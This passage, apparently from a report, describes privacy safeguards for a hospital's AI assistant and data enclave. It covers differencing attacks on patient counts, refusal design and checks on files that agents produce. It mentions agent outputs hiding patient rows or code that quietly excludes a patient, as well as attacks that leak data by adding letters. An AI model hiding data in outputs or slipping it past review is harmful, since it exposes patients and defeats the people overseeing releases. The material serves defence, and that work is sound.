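| Search for names and numbers that identify a patient | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Reader, human or model, who sees one answer | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
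| Comparison with earlier answers | Nothing to compare | Fails: the two sets of patients differ by one |

For the last check, the system has to log every figure it releases to any user, along with a coded list of the patients counted and a list of everyone the question covered, which here was 600 people for the first question and 599 for the second.

A refusal must not reveal the neighbour's diagnosis. If the system refused only when the patients differed by between one and nine people, a refusal would show that she has hepatitis C, because the system would have answered the second question if she didn't. It must therefore also refuse when the difference is zero, unless the question covers exactly the same people as an earlier one, in which case it can repeat the stored answer.

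Rounding is not a reliable substitute. Rounding to the nearest five turns both 14 and 13 into 15, which hides the neighbour. But if the true counts were 13 and 12, the assistant would report 15 and 10, and only the patient aged 90 or over could account for the change.

The assistant can avoid the problem with its first answer. Because 14 patients can't be split into two groups of at least ten, it can say "14 patients have hepatitis C, and I can't break this figure down further". It would say the same about any count below 20, so the refusal reveals nothing about who the patients are. If the colleague needs to know about age, the assistant can combine clinics. Suppose the group's clinics together have 160 such patients, of whom 138 are under 80 and 22 are older. Those figures pass the threshold, and subtracting the earlier answer from the total leaves 146 patients, far more than ten. The hospital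 could release the figures as a fixed table and answer later questions from it.

In a similar example from Anthropic, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. The company doesn't count this as a breach unless it lets someone learn something about an identifiable person. That is reasonable for its data because nobody outside can tell whose conversations a random sample includes. The hospital can't use the same rule, because everybody in a small town may know who attends the clinic.

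### A file made by an agent

Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a table and a chart of the 160 patients by age. The agent returns a workbook with a summary, a hidden sheet with a row for each patient, and a notebook that still shows a count for each year of age. A reviewer could search for all of this by hand, but it's safer to make the agent submit something simpler.

The enclave would accept only formats with little room for hidden data, such as plain text for tables and code and flat images for charts, as the Northern Irish health service already prefers. The agent would submit its code separately, with a list of the results it wants to release. The enclave would then rerun the code and consider only the listed results for release, so intermediate tables would stay inside. ACRO or similar software would check the listed results, and the system would compare them with earlier releases,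 as it does for the assistant.

The code needs checking too, because it may include a line that excludes one patient by ID number or a comment that quotes a letter. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of private chatbot conversations, is an example of a clean package. Its public files include the code, the rules, the totals and a digital fingerprint of each source file, but no transcripts or user IDs. Its examples are invented rather than quoted from real users.

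Rerunning the code doesn't show that it is correct. Researchers at University College London, writing for DARE UK, tested AI models small enough to run inside an enclave on preparing survey data for research. The best completed the tasks up to 87.9% of the time. Smaller models more often made silent errors, where the code runs normally but gives a wrong result. If such an error counted six patients several times each, the table could report 14 and pass a threshold of ten. The enclave's own software should therefore count distinct patients in the original records, not in a dataset the agent has prepared.

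### The review in order

Together, these checks form one procedure for answers and reports, with a shorter version for agents' files. The evidence for its steps varies widely, and even the most familiar one, the minimum count, rests on custom. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) suggests one reason, as it reports no known malicious attacks on anonymised data outside research and journalism.

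| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Let the system search only letters that the user may read, and give everybody else cleared figures | Supported: attacks on unprotected systems succeed, and they can only reach what the system can fetch |
| 2. For a report, fix the questions first, try them on invented letters and allow "does not apply" | Supported for accuracy by Anthropic's pilot |
| 3. Count verified patients behind each figure and apply the threshold | Borrowed from tables |
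| 4. Check for class disclosure, and limit how much of the material comes from one patient | Borrowed from tables; the limit is untested for text |
| 5. Compare each figure's patients with those behind all earlier figures, treating zero as too small | Arithmetic shows that it catches pairs like 14 and 13; untested in a working assistant |
| 6. Have a model that can't see the letters write the text from cleared figures | Partly supported: Urania works this way and leaks less, but its text is vague |
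| 7. Search the text for names, numbers and phrases copied from letters | Supported for strings with a predictable form |
| 8. Let a language model flag indirect descriptions, but never approve a text | Supported as a limit, since a model passed all 163 leaking groups; its value as a flag is untested |
| 9. Have a person read whatever leaves the hospital and ask who might recognise somebody | Borrowed from enclaves, which don't know their own error rate |
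| 10. Record the release, the patients behind it and who received it | Borrowed from enclaves |
| For agents' files: restrict formats, run the code again and keep only listed results | Borrowed from enclaves; untested with agents |

Steps 3 to 5 can run in seconds, so an assistant can apply them to every answer that consists of figures. Step 9 is too slow for 10,000 answers a day, so it suits reports and the few answers that leave the hospital.

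The hospital can test the untested steps together before it opens the system to staff. It could fill a copy of the system with letters about invented patients, some as exposed as the 93-year-old, and give outside testers two weeks with it, as Anthropic did. The testers should also be able to question the assistant and add their own letters. The Imperial team could do neither, and Annamalai and colleagues attacked successfully by adding letters.
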